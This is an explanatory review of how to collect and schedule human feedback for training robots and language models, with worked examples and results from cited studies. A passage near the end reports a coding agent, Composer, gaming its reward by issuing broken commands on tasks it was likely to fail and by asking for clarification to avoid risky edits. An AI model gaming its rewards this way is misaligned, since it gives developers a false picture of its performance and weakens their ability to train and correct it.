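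Interventions show what a person won't tolerate, but they convey mild preferences poorly, because someone may not intervene over a badly folded blanket. The algorithm nevertheless treats the absence of an intervention as agreement. It also assumes that the person pays attention throughout training and always acts well when in control.

### Takeovers on real robots

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which later work on real robots commonly uses as a baseline. A robot arm starts with demonstrations and practises by reinforcement learning, while a person takes over when it gets into trouble. Unlike Proxy Value Propagation, HIL-SERL rewards the arm for completing the task.

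HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for everything that happens during practice. *UniIntervene++* (2026) says that takeovers go in both. Training draws equally from the two stores, so if the demonstration store holds 500 steps and the practice store holds 20,000, each demonstration-store step comes up about 40 times as often as each practice-store step. The algorithm learns from takeovers more than from ordinary practice, but it doesn't have to copy them. It raises the value of a takeover's actions if they tend to lead to success, but it doesn't use the fact that the person rejected what the robot was doing.

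Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, report that HIL-SERL had high success rates on a range of tasks in its original tests. In their own tests on five tasks, though, including unscrewing a cap and plugging in a power cable, its success rates ranged from 0% to 17%. Their method passed 90% on all five after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. Both methods started from the same 20 demonstrations per task. These results show that HIL-SERL can fail when robot time is short, but not how well it would do with more training or with tuning by its developers.

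### When the corrections are unreliable

People who take over a robot often do so late and sometimes clumsily. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. The researchers judged each action with a separate policy and value estimate that they had trained to do the tasks well.

Takeovers differed from other moments in that progress had stalled or gone backwards over the preceding steps. The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was usually no worse than its actions at other times, so an algorithm that penalizes only that action, as Proxy Value Propagation does, may penalize the wrong one. The corrections were also worse than human demonstrations, and often worse than what the trained robot eventually did. Some of the mismatch came from different but equally workable plans, such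 as grasping an object from the left or the right.

People also intervene at different moments in similar situations. *GAINS* (2026) attributes this to fatigue, slow reactions and subjective judgement. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad data, because their complex bodies are hard to control remotely.

Copying flawed corrections indefinitely can limit a robot's performance. Luo and colleagues trained two versions of their system to route cables. One was permanently penalized for departing from human-like actions, while the other could depart from them within limits. After about 70 minutes, the penalized version succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 90% for the other. They ran each version only once.

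Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, look for the parts of a correction that are dependable. They begin with a large pretrained robot policy, leave it unchanged, and train a small second policy to adjust its proposed movements. A separate network predicts how a person would correct each proposal and how much those corrections vary for each joint. The small policy then has to keep the following quantity low:

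ρ = average over joints of ((policy's action − predicted correction) / σ)²

where σ is the predicted spread of corrections for that joint. Suppose the policy differs from the predicted correction by 0.1 on two joints. If σ is 0.05 for one and 0.15 for the other, they contribute 4 and about 0.44. The policy has to follow people closely where they are consistent and is freer to find its own solution elsewhere. In Zhao's data on plugging in a phone charger, the least consistent joint did vary about three times as much as the most consistent one.

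With 20 episodes of corrections and 70 of practice per task, BEE succeeded in 100% of trials at plugging in the charger, 85% at hanging up a snack packet and 90% at aligning a cloth. RLT, a method that trains directly on the corrections, succeeded in 58%, 22% and 73%. People also controlled the robot less with BEE. On the snack task, they did so for 17% of steps, compared with 62% with RLT. RLT reached 97% on the charger with about three times as much practice, so part of BEE's advantage was that it learned faster.

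Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each takeover as a comparison. The person's action is the preferred one and the robot's is the rejected one, and training moves the policy towards the first and away from the second. The strength of this push depends on a learned weight, whose target is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(s, human action) − Q(s, robot's current action))))

Q here estimates future success at the task. β is 0.5 when the two actions have equal Q values, about 0.65 when the human action's value is 0.6 higher, and about 0.35 when it is 0.6 lower. The person's influence therefore shrinks when the robot seems to have found a better action.

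| Task | OHP-RL | HIL-SERL | Modified Proxy Value Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 36% | 32% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 16% | 34% |

Mo and colleagues also made the corrections deliberately crude. The person only moved the arm somewhere safe instead of putting it back on course. Success with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%. For SiLRI, a method that imitates corrections more directly, it fell from 66% to 30%.

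These methods can afford to doubt the person because they have a separate signal of success. With values, there may be no such signal. Suppose the tidying robot earns reward for a clear sofa, and the owner keeps taking back the newspaper it wants to recycle. By the robot's estimate, recycling is the better action, so OHP-RL would give the owner's objection less weight, even though that objection is the only evidence of what the owner wants. BEE could go wrong in another way. If two people in the house correct the robot differently, the spread may reflect a real disagreement, and relaxing the constraint would ignore both of them. (Zhao and colleagues leave multiple operators to future work.)

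People can be poor at guiding the gripper's movements, but they are still the authority on where the newspaper belongs. After someone takes over from the robot, it would probably help to ask whether it was doing the job badly or doing the wrong job. Trainers could then discount corrections to the robot's movements when it finds a better movement, and keep corrections about which job to do.

### Why a good rating may not mean "good"

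Ratings are the least demanding form of guidance. The person watches the agent and presses a button for good or bad, or gives a number, and the trainers store the rating with the behaviour it refers to. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents a rating as a stretch of behaviour plus a number on a fixed scale, and a reward model can learn to predict that number. This assumes that a given number means the same level of quality throughout training.

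*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reported that trainers often judge an agent against its own recent behaviour, and introduced an algorithm called COACH based on this observation. The algorithm treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage over what the current policy would achieve on average.

Suppose the owner privately values a mug on the shelf at 8, on the counter at 5 and on the floor at 1. At first the robot mostly drops mugs on the floor, for an average of 2. When it leaves one on the counter, the advantage is +3 and the owner presses "good". Weeks later the robot usually puts mugs on the shelf and averages 7. Now a mug on the counter has an advantage of −2, and the owner presses "bad". The owner's values haven't changed, but the two ratings contradict each other if the trainers read them as fixed scores.

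COACH avoids the contradiction by using each rating immediately to make the action more or less likely under the current policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of the algorithm converges if the feedback equals the advantage. The same argument implies that, when training happens in rounds, old ratings can mislead a reward model even if the owner has been consistent. Pooling all the labels worked best in Wolf's experiment, but those labels were comparisons from a judge that never changed. Trainers can ask people to rate against written standards, or have them rate some old clips again to see whether the scores have changed.

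Delay adds more noise, because a rating arrives after the action it refers to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that a lag of just over one second worked for its task and trainers, whereas the original COACH work assumed 0.2 seconds. The lag has to be set for each person and task, or ratings are credited to the wrong action.

### Ratings with an explanation

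A rating also leaves out what the person was looking at. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) tested whether it is worth asking for this information in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, EXPAND, asks people to rate a decision as good or bad and to mark the parts of the image that matter for it. In *Enduro*, a car-racing game, software outlined the cars and lanes automatically, and the person only had to deselect the irrelevant ones.

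During training, EXPAND makes copies of each image with the unmarked areas blurred, and penalises the agent if its action values differ between the original and the copies. This teaches the agent to ignore the unmarked areas. In EXPAND, unlike in COACH, "good" means that the action was the best available, regardless of what the agent had been doing before. Guan and colleagues chose this meaning partly because it suits algorithms that reuse stored experience.

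In the user study, people trained the agent for up to 30 minutes. They gave an average of 2,405 ratings without explanations, or 2,026 with them. (Both figures exceed one per second, probably because the software applied each judgement to all the frames from roughly the previous two seconds.) The agent learned considerably more from the explained ratings, although there were 16% fewer of them. In tests with simulated feedback on the same game, EXPAND reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while a leading method that used only ratings needed 120,000.

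The human result comes from one game, with three training runs per method. Marking objects is also easy on a road, where the relevant objects are mostly the cars that are close. The owner of the tidying robot could mark the newspaper as the reason for a bad rating, but they would need words to explain that they hadn't finished reading it.

### Values that people struggle to state

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes remarks from most other feedback because remarks refer to features of behaviour instead of particular instances. For example, the remark "Don't throw away anything I'm still reading" applies even to newspapers the robot has never seen. Trainers can turn the remark into a constraint on the reward model, or give it to a language model that judges behaviour. But people may not know what their rule is until they see a case that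 breaks it.

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a chat system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. They asked 21 people to define "respectful" behaviour for an agent picking apples in a small grid world, where each of four agents owned an orchard. The system showed a few varied episodes, and the participant explained in one to three sentences whether the agent had been respectful. A language model then guessed which features the person cared about and suggested others, such as whether the agent picked up litter. Participants could revise their answers before the system asked about a case where its prediction was uncertain. The whole conversation became part of the prompt for a language model that labelled new episodes as respectful or not.

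Participants used 12 different features between them, and only two people used the same set. Some cared about the order of events, such as whether the agent cleared litter before eating an apple, which can't be seen in a single snapshot. Many began with a simple rule about staying in one's own orchard and refined it as they saw more examples.

To test the reward models, participants labelled 50 further episodes. Blair and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing scores 50%. The language model scored 68% when it saw the dialogue and 59% when it saw only the explanations from before the reflection. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels also scored 59%. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, so averaging people's values had lost the information in them.

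Part of the gain from reflection may come from people giving the test labels after the dialogue. Some had revised their views by then, so a model given only their earlier explanations was working from outdated information. The dialogue would still be worth having, because people presumably want the agent to follow their later views.

A second study was less favourable to the dialogue. Nine people decided whether a self-driving car should swerve in unavoidable accidents. The dialogue scored 65% and the explanations alone 53%, but networks trained on 30 labels per person scored 79% when trained separately for each person and 77% when trained on everyone's labels together. The dialogue took about 18 minutes, while 30 labels would have taken about seven at the participants' average speed. Plain labels seem to be a better use of time where people largely agree and trainers can list the relevant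 features in advance. Neither study trained an agent on the resulting rewards.

For a large project, even a good conversation may miss most of what the user wants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who ask a language-model agent to build a website from a one-line request. Its system, Scalable Interactive Oversight, splits the request into a tree of small decisions. At each branch, the user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarises the answers and uses them to revise the rest of the tree, then writes a requirements document for the agent to follow.

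Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 websites. A language model simulated the non-expert user, with access to a hidden document describing what the user wanted. Another model scored the final document by the share of those requirements it met.

| Model writing the document (all from 2025) | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
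| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline improvement of 54% compares the tree with free conversation on Gemini. Compared with the coding tool that asked no questions, the tree's gain was 19% on Gemini and under 4% on Claude. Free conversation did worse than asking no questions on two of the three models, so asking people questions does not always help.

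The study's only real user was a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases. The scores rose as this person answered more questions, but the study did not compare its way of asking with any other. A simulated user that can consult a finished specification also avoids the main difficulty in Blair's study, where people were still working out what they wanted.

Developers can also use the answers to train the system to ask better questions. Zhou and colleagues gave a smaller model a penalty equal to the share of its questions that received "don't care", so three such answers out of ten meant a penalty of 0.3. The average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, and fell on two of the three parts of the document that the training had not covered. Adding an expert-style score of the document raised the average to 0.559. Users can easily report that a question is irrelevant, but they may not notice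 when an important question is missing.

### Matching the form to the situation

Trainers can combine these forms, and the best choice changes as the agent improves. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each situation.

| Situation | What to ask for | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do almost nothing, and a person can do the task | Demonstrations | Accidental habits look the same as preferences |
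| The agent mostly copes, but some mistakes are costly | Interventions | People must watch constantly, and they react late |
| Corrections are clumsy, but success is easy to check | Interventions that the agent may improve on, as in BEE or OHP-RL | The agent may override a wish that the success signal leaves out |
| People can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it | Comparisons | Each answer carries little information and no reason |
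| The current policy needs quick, cheap correction | Ratings, used promptly | Standards rise with the agent, so old ratings mislead |
| The agent reacts to irrelevant details | Ratings with the relevant objects marked | A mark shows what matters but not why |
| People differ over a value or are still working it out | Dialogue about varied examples | Definitions change during the conversation |
| A long project involves many choices the user hasn't considered | A sequence of multiple-choice questions | An early misunderstanding can shape everything that follows |

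## Setting how often to ask

Trainers have to decide how long the agent should practise before they ask for more feedback. Interventions are an exception, because somebody has to watch the agent whenever it runs. Suppose the owner of the tidying robot judges one batch of clips and then goes away for a month. The robot can practise undisturbed, but in the second week it reaches the coffee table, and none of the owner's labels apply to the pills there. If the robot sent new clips every ten minutes instead, the trainers could keep the reward model up to date, but the owner would spend every evening judging clips. For each update, the trainers also have to refit the reward model, retrain the policy and test the result.

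There is no formula for the best interval. In 2022, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the playhouse study, still listed as an open question how best to interleave training and interaction. Later experiments show more clearly what goes wrong when the interval is too long or too short.

### Asking while the agent trains

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind collected human comparisons of the policy's clips while training continued, rather than at fixed intervals. They trained the policy, collected comparisons and fitted the reward model in three parallel processes, none of which waited for the others to finish. The rewards therefore changed while the policy was learning from them, so the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with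 such changes.

Contractors compared clips that lasted one to two seconds, and took three to five seconds to answer an average question. They could declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. The simulated robots needed 700 comparisons per task and the Atari games 5,500, which came to between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The contractors had to be available while the agent trained, so they signed up for time slots. If the server ran out of clips, they waited a minute and reloaded the page.

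With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games were harder. With 3,300 labels from a simulated judge, the *Pong* and *BeamRider* agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, but an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. The method could also teach behaviour that nobody had written a reward for. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a driving agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

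Christiano and colleagues also tested asking all the questions at the start, with a simulated judge giving the answers. In *Pong*, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies never ended. A beginner at *Pong* loses many points and wins very few, so the early clips probably gave plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little about winning. Once the agent stopped missing, the reward model gave it no further useful guidance. Questions asked at that stage would have included clips of endless rallies, which a person could have marked as worse than winning a point.

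The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Since the two costs were similar, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. The relative cost of computing and labelling also affects how often to ask for feedback. If retraining is much more expensive than labelling, it makes sense to collect a large batch of labels before each update. If the judges are expensive, more frequent updates let them spend their time on the agent's current behaviour.

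### Asking more at the beginning

The questions in the 2017 experiments did not arrive at a constant rate. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy that acted at random, before training began. After that, the rate fell according to

rate after T frames ∝ T₀ / (T + T₀)

where T₀ was 2 million frames for the robots and 5 million for the games. The rate is at its full value when T is 0, half of it when T equals T₀, and a tenth when T is nine times T₀. The Atari runs lasted 50 million frames. They began with 500 comparisons of random play, and the rate then dropped in steps, once every 5 million frames. On that schedule, about 1,700 of the other 5,000 labels would come in the first tenth of training and only about 170 in the last.

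The aim was to have a good reward model from the start and still collect some labels on the situations the agent met later. The Atari reward models also trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that older labels would not outweigh new ones. But the contractors worked at uneven speeds. One did not follow the schedule, and the robot's progress became irregular. In the games, human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human error, disagreement between contractors and bunched labels could all have contributed.

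*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a stricter system, in which training paused if the labels were late. The number of labels required before training episode n was

l(n) = L₀ + (L − L₀) × (1 − (1 − n/N)²)

where L₀ is the number of labels at the start, L is the final total, and N is the number of episodes, here 2 million. Halfway through training, 75% of the labels due after the start must have arrived. The last tenth of training adds only 1% of them. The software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting, so that people always had something to label. Collecting labels during training was important for writing summaries but not for simpler tasks about style. A simple style probably looks much the same in the first agent's text as in the last one's, so early labels remain useful.

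Asking less often as training goes on is probably no better than asking at a constant rate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared falling, rising and constant rates with the same total number of labels, using simulated robots and simulated judges. Neither the falling nor the rising rate was much better than the constant one.

A falling rate is even harder to justify for teaching values. The tidying robot can't offer its owner a choice between two competent ways of tidying until late in training, when a falling rate supplies the fewest labels. The later choices are also more difficult. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Anthropic trained a chat assistant on comparisons, an up-to-date reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on answers from the first model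 but only 67% on answers from the latest ones. A constant rate, with some labels saved for the end, seems a better default.

### How quickly guidance goes out of date

The best figures on ageing labels come from chat characters that Meta deployed on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on four successive batches of human comparisons from late 2024. Each model used all the labels available by its date and was tested on every batch. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred reply, where guessing would score 50%.

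| Labels used up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. It did no worse on the December batch than on the October one, so age alone doesn't explain the loss. Each batch seems to have had its own patterns, which a model could learn only from that batch's labels. These labels came from people who judged replies in recorded conversations. When people instead chatted with the characters themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to 50.3% on the next, about the same as guessing.

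The annotators' instructions had stayed largely the same, so new instructions are unlikely to have caused the drop. New labels also did little harm to performance on earlier batches. These reward models were unreliable on the new replies, though nothing they had learned about the old ones was false.

Meta also ran a live test in which it trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Training on the newer conversations increased the depth of engagement (a measure of how much active users used the characters) by 10.6% and the breadth of engagement (which reflects how many people used them) by 1.6%. Engagement is a poor proxy for values, though, since people can spend hours on something they would rather give up.

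Bai and colleagues tested more directly whether people prefer the result. They trained two assistants with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. The first used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the original model. The second used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from an improved system, and 15,000 from models that the researchers had been updating roughly every week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The experiment covered only helpfulness, and the crowdworkers may have become better judges as the project went on. The experiment shows the benefit of spreading questions over successive models, but it did not compare weekly updates with daily or monthly ones.

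The interval that matters is the time since somebody outside the training loop last gave a judgement, because updating a reward model on new experience is of little use if the model supplies its own labels. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), an image generator trained against an automatic judge of its own pictures. When the judge stayed fixed, its agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the run, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. The researchers then updated the judge on current pictures after every 2,000 training steps, using the judge's own labels. Agreement reached 0.50 after the first update but only 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within each round. A tidying robot that updated its reward model every night from the model's own labels could drift in the same way.

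### When updates come too soon

A very short interval can also disrupt learning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that periodically refits the reward model to its existing labels, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's behaviour. In an experiment with a small language model that wrote summaries, refitting every 10,000 training samples did significantly worse than refitting less often.

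The likely reason is that the policy's training algorithm compares the reward for each answer with its own estimate of the expected reward, and a new reward model makes that estimate wrong. The errors remained large for roughly the first 20,000 samples, so when the reward model was updated every 10,000 samples, it changed again before the estimate could settle. Short intervals could still help when total training is very limited, because they did better early in the run.

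Extra updates also brought diminishing gains. Ordinary RLHF with one reward model won 59.7% of comparisons. Two rounds of the new method won 68.6%, three won 71.7%, four won 74.4% and five won 74.9%. These figures come from a single run. No new labels arrived between rounds, so the results are more relevant to how often to retrain than to how often to ask for feedback.

### From eight rounds to three thousand

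Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared long and short intervals directly at Google DeepMind. Their policy was a language model called Gemma, with 9 billion parameters. For each request, it wrote two responses, and a simulated judge chose between them. The judge was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The researchers had 200,000 training requests and collected the choices in batches of 64. They tested four methods:

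- **Offline training** collects every choice from the original policy, fits one reward model and then trains the policy.
- **Periodic training** stops after every 400 batches, retrains the reward model and policy on all the choices so far, and uses the new policy to collect the next batches.
- **Online training** makes a small update to the reward model and the policy after every batch.
- **Information-directed exploration** is online training that also picks the pairs of responses from which the reward model should learn most.

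Each round of the periodic method covers 400 batches of 64 choices, or 25,600 choices, so 200,000 choices take about eight rounds. Asghari and colleagues report that shorter periods gave better results, but the amount of training grows quickly as periods shorten because both networks restart from their initial weights every round. With K equal rounds, training processes the first round's data K times, the second round's K − 1 times, and so on, for a total of (K + 1)/2 times as much data as a single pass. That is 4.5 times as much for eight rounds and 8.5 times for 16. Stopping after every batch would mean 3,125 rounds and more than 1,500 times as much data. Online training avoids this by adjusting the existing networks instead of restarting them.

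**The update rules.** The reward model learns from each choice through the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy then learns from pairs of responses. For a response Y paired with an alternative Y′, the training signal is

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2

where P is the reward model's prediction. A positive signal makes Y more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The policy trains on each pair in both orders. If P is 0.8, the better response gets +0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. A second term penalises the policy for moving too far from an "anchor", which is a running average of its own recent weights. The anchor moves along with the policy, so it slows sudden changes without tying the policy to its starting point.

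In online training, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 requests, and the judge compares two random responses to each request. After the reward model is trained on these choices, the policy trains on the judged pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then generates responses to another 64 requests, which are not judged, and trains on two pairs for each. A batch of 64 judgements therefore supports training on 256 pairs.

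Agents trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Trainers can go back to a version from before the collapse or slow the learning down, but both options gave worse results than the new method, which adds a small positive number ε, called an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. If ε were 0.05, the example's signals of +0.30 and −0.30 would become +0.35 and −0.25. With the nudge, training did not collapse, even at full learning speed.

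The researchers do not explain in detail why this works. A negative signal discourages a response without indicating what the policy should write instead, so over thousands of updates, probability could shift towards text that nobody has judged. One plausible explanation is that the nudge counteracts this shift by slightly favouring responses that the policy already writes.

Information-directed exploration chooses which pair of responses to ask the judge about by adding 100 small networks to the reward model. The networks start from different random weights and learn from the same choices, so their predictions tend to differ in cases that those choices have not settled. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every network predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the first response, and the algorithm asks about the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.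 If three networks predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the variance is about 0.11. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero, because the predictions match even though each gives the two responses equal chances.

In one example, the request was to classify the sentiment of a remark about drinking water. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because choosing between them would reveal almost nothing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

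This rule can waste questions on getting more detail about responses already known to be poor. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared a similar rule with one that picks two responses that each have some chance of being the best, and the second rule needed fewer questions. That study updated the reward model after every 32 choices but left the language model unchanged.

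Asghari and colleagues scored each policy by its win rate against the original model on 1,000 new requests. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000, a saving of more than ten times. Frequent updates account for only part of this saving, because information-directed exploration also selected its questions and needed the nudge to train stably. Shorter intervals did help, since plain online training also did much better than offline training.

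**The projected saving.** The researchers also predicted that their method would need only a million choices to match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold saving. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, a is the number at which the curve passes 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Ten times as many choices reduce the share of lost comparisons by about 21% if b is 0.1, and by about 37% if b is 0.2. The advantage of a method with a larger b grows with the number of choices. For the saving to grow from ten times to a thousand, b has to be a little over twice as large for the new method as for offline training.

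The thousandfold figure is much less certain than the tenfold one. There were only 200,000 training requests, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as anyone tested. A small error in b would greatly change the estimate.

Even the tenfold saving may not hold with human judges. The simulated judge answered at once, was always available and never changed its judgements. It also scored the final test, so a policy could score higher by matching that judge's particular preferences. Each task called for only a single response. Asghari and colleagues leave conversations with several turns, and agents whose actions have delayed consequences, to future work. To use the same schedule with the tidying robot, the trainers would need to give 64 new judgements before each of more than 3,000 updates.

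### The rhythms that laboratories have disclosed

Developers rarely say how often they update their models, but the published examples range from five hours to about five weeks.

| System | How often | Main source of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | New models roughly every week, for about five weeks | Crowdworkers' comparisons |
| Llama 2, Meta, 2023 | New labels every week, with five successive versions | Annotators' comparisons |
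| Meta's chat characters, 2024–25 | Eight versions in about nine months | Annotators' comparisons and users' behaviour |
| Composer, Cursor, 2026 | A new version as often as every five hours | Users' reactions |

Labelling and retraining can run at different paces. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models with freely available weights, people supplied more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Meta produced only five versions by RLHF in that time. It considered it important to gather labels on the latest version before training the next, to limit distribution shift. Steady labelling keeps annotators employed and builds up enough data to make each retraining worthwhile.

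*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the five-hour cycle used to train Composer, a coding agent from the software company Cursor. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It releases the new version if its performance on a set of tests hasn't declined significantly. Because the cycle is so short, almost all the training data comes from the version being trained. Older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation. In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

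This approach depends on having a very large number of users. No single person has to answer often, and most are never asked anything, because the system records what they do instead. The owner of one tidying robot can't give feedback as often as all those users combined.

Fast updates did not prevent Composer from exploiting its rewards. The system originally ignored examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. The number of edits would have kept falling if the developers had not noticed and changed the reward.

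Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect reactions to come more slowly as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. The feedback should also become clearer, because people will be judging finished work. For agents that work for a day at a time, a five-hour cycle would end before most of the feedback arrived.

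None of these developers published a comparison of different feedback intervals. Their choices show which intervals are practical for a given number of people and amount of computing power, but the best interval for another agent could be different.

### A procedure for choosing the interval

The following steps combine these findings. No study has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Find the shortest practical interval.** Add up the time the agent needs to gather new experience, the time people need to judge it, and the time for retraining and testing. If the tidying robot works during the day, its owner judges clips after dinner and training runs overnight, the minimum is one day. The test should come before the new version goes into use, as it does in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a customer support system that retrains periodically on staff feedback.

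2. **Start with four to eight equal rounds.** This is a rough guess based on experiments with language models, where gains slowed after about three to five rounds. An owner who can make 600 comparisons could give 100 in each of five rounds and keep the last 100 for later. If the agent can update safely in small steps, more rounds may be worthwhile.

3. **Measure how out of date the reward model was.** After each round, hold back some of the new labels and use them to test both the old reward model and the retrained one. Testing both on the same labels matters, because later choices are often harder and even a current model will do worse on them. On Meta's December batch, the old model scored 61.9% and the new one 74.2%. A gap of that size is a reason to ask sooner. If the gap is close to zero, the next interval can be longer.

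4. **Check that the test is large enough.** With 60 held-back comparisons and an accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. With 1,000, which is how many the Llama 2 developers held back from each batch, it is about three. A household should therefore combine results from several rounds before changing the schedule.

5. **Look for the point where training went too far.** Save several versions of the policy during each round and ask people to compare them. If they prefer an earlier version to the last one, train for less time before asking again. A cheaper warning is to split the labels in half, fit a reward model to each half, and train the policy against only one of them. When Bai and colleagues did this, the two models' scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples. Both models learn from the same kind of old experience, however,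 so they may share mistakes, and people could become dissatisfied before the scores diverge.

6. **Ask early if there are signs of trouble.** *SHERLOCK* (2025), a system that helps online retailers investigate fraud, starts retraining when its seven-day average performance drops by 5% from its stable level. Meta uses a warning sign from training itself. One version of its chat characters beat the previous version 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. After release, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far.

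7. **Set a maximum interval.** A performance score can stay level while the owner's wishes change. The robot may still be clearing the floor as well as ever after the cat arrives and the low shelves become the wrong place for everything. A short review every month, even when nothing seems wrong, would give the owner a chance to say so.

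## Selecting the cases people see

A tidying robot might record a thousand short clips in a day, while its owner might agree to compare only twenty pairs. The trainers need a rule for picking those pairs, and another for when the robot should call the owner over while it is working. The clips can wait until the evening, but the call has to come early enough for the owner to prevent an accident, such as a broken vase.

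Picking clips at random is simple but misses rare cases. If one clip in 500 shows the robot handling pills, twenty random pairs (forty clips) have only about an 8% chance of including one.

### Asking where reward models disagree

Uncertainty sampling looks for the cases that existing labels have not settled. Like information-directed exploration, the selection rule in Google DeepMind's work on frequent updates, it trains several models on the same labels and looks for disagreement between them. Suppose five reward models score three pairs:

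| First clip | Second clip | Models preferring the first | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy in the basket | Toy under the sofa | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Mug on the shelf | Mug on the counter | 4 of 5 | 0.16 |
| Newspaper recycled | Newspaper left on the sofa | 3 of 5 | 0.24 |

The last column uses a formula from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). If a share p of the models rates the first clip higher, their disagreement is p(1 − p), the variance of their votes. The newspaper pair has the highest value, so it goes to the owner.

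*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chose this kind of sampling for its simulated control tasks because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier benchmark. However, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports that such sampling worsened performance on some tasks.

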